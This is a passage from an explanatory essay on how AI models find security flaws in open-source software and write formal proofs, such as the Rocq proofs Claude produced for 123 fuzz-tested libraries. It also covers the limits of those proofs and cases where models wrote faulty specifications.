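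A project can have many users but too few people to fix the flaws that reviewers find. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source projects for security flaws, and people check each finding before the company reports it. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that 629 (12%) had been fixed. Maintainers may have had little time to deal with the latest reports, and may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic. The figures are not broken down by language, so they don't show whether projects in less popular languages fix a smaller share of their flaws.

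Maintainers also can't safely let a model decide which reports to read first. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those were too high. Severity depends on how people install and use a program, which is hard to tell from its source code.

### Proof in place of reading

Formal verification is a way to check a program without reading all of it. Somebody writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker tests each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI very well. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have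 people review it.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 took experts years, although the kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

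The project started from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. The libraries already had these tests through OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so Anthropic and Theorem restated each test as a claim that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of each claim in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's checker verified it. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the library's code first. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

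For less popular languages, the most promising feature of these proofs is that they concern compiled programs, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains that a proof about source code needs a mathematical description of the programming language. Each language needs its own description, and some may not have one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives COBOL, an old language still in wide use, as an example of a language that could lack both the description and the tools. But C, Rust and Zig all compile to the same kind of machine instructions, so one description of the processor can serve them all. A proof about those instructions also holds even if the compiler has bugs.

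The approach would be harder to use for Python and JavaScript, the languages that models most often choose by default. Programs in these languages normally run inside another large program, which the proof would also have to cover.

### What the proofs leave out

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points to the 123 libraries, so a program that uses a library in some other way gets no assurance. It also assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, which is much less common in computers and servers than x86. It would not cover the freezing chat server, because a server handles many things at once. Work on x86 has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for one x86 program running on Linux, which the two companies believe is the first of its kind to be published.

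A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. For example, a donation page might subtract its fee instead of adding it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that such logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest worked best. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, somebody has to state what it should do, which takes much more thought than stating that it should not crash.

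Models can write these statements too, but they often get them wrong. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked a model to put a false claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number makes 3^x equal to 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would accept the proof because every step is valid.

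The same thing happens with software. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the description in a well-known paper on the general method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. As with the habit of using NumPy, the model produced the familiar published version when the task called for something else. Across several leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress that the job still needs experts, but the studies they cite come from other researchers.

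Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, ran into a similar limit. Its proofs exposed design problems but could miss faults where the actual program differed from the version the proofs described. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this gap, although someone still has to check the descriptions of the processor and Linux.

Proof can therefore replace a lot of code reading, but someone still has to read the specification, and far fewer programmers can read Rocq than Rust. This is hardly a problem for the 123 libraries, because "the program does not crash" is easy to understand and the fuzz tests already existed. The maintainers of a new library would have to write those tests first. The chat server's developer can say in plain English that every message must reach everyone in the room exactly once. If an agent translates that sentence into Rocq and proves that the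 server satisfies it, she still needs someone who can tell her whether the Rocq version means the same thing.
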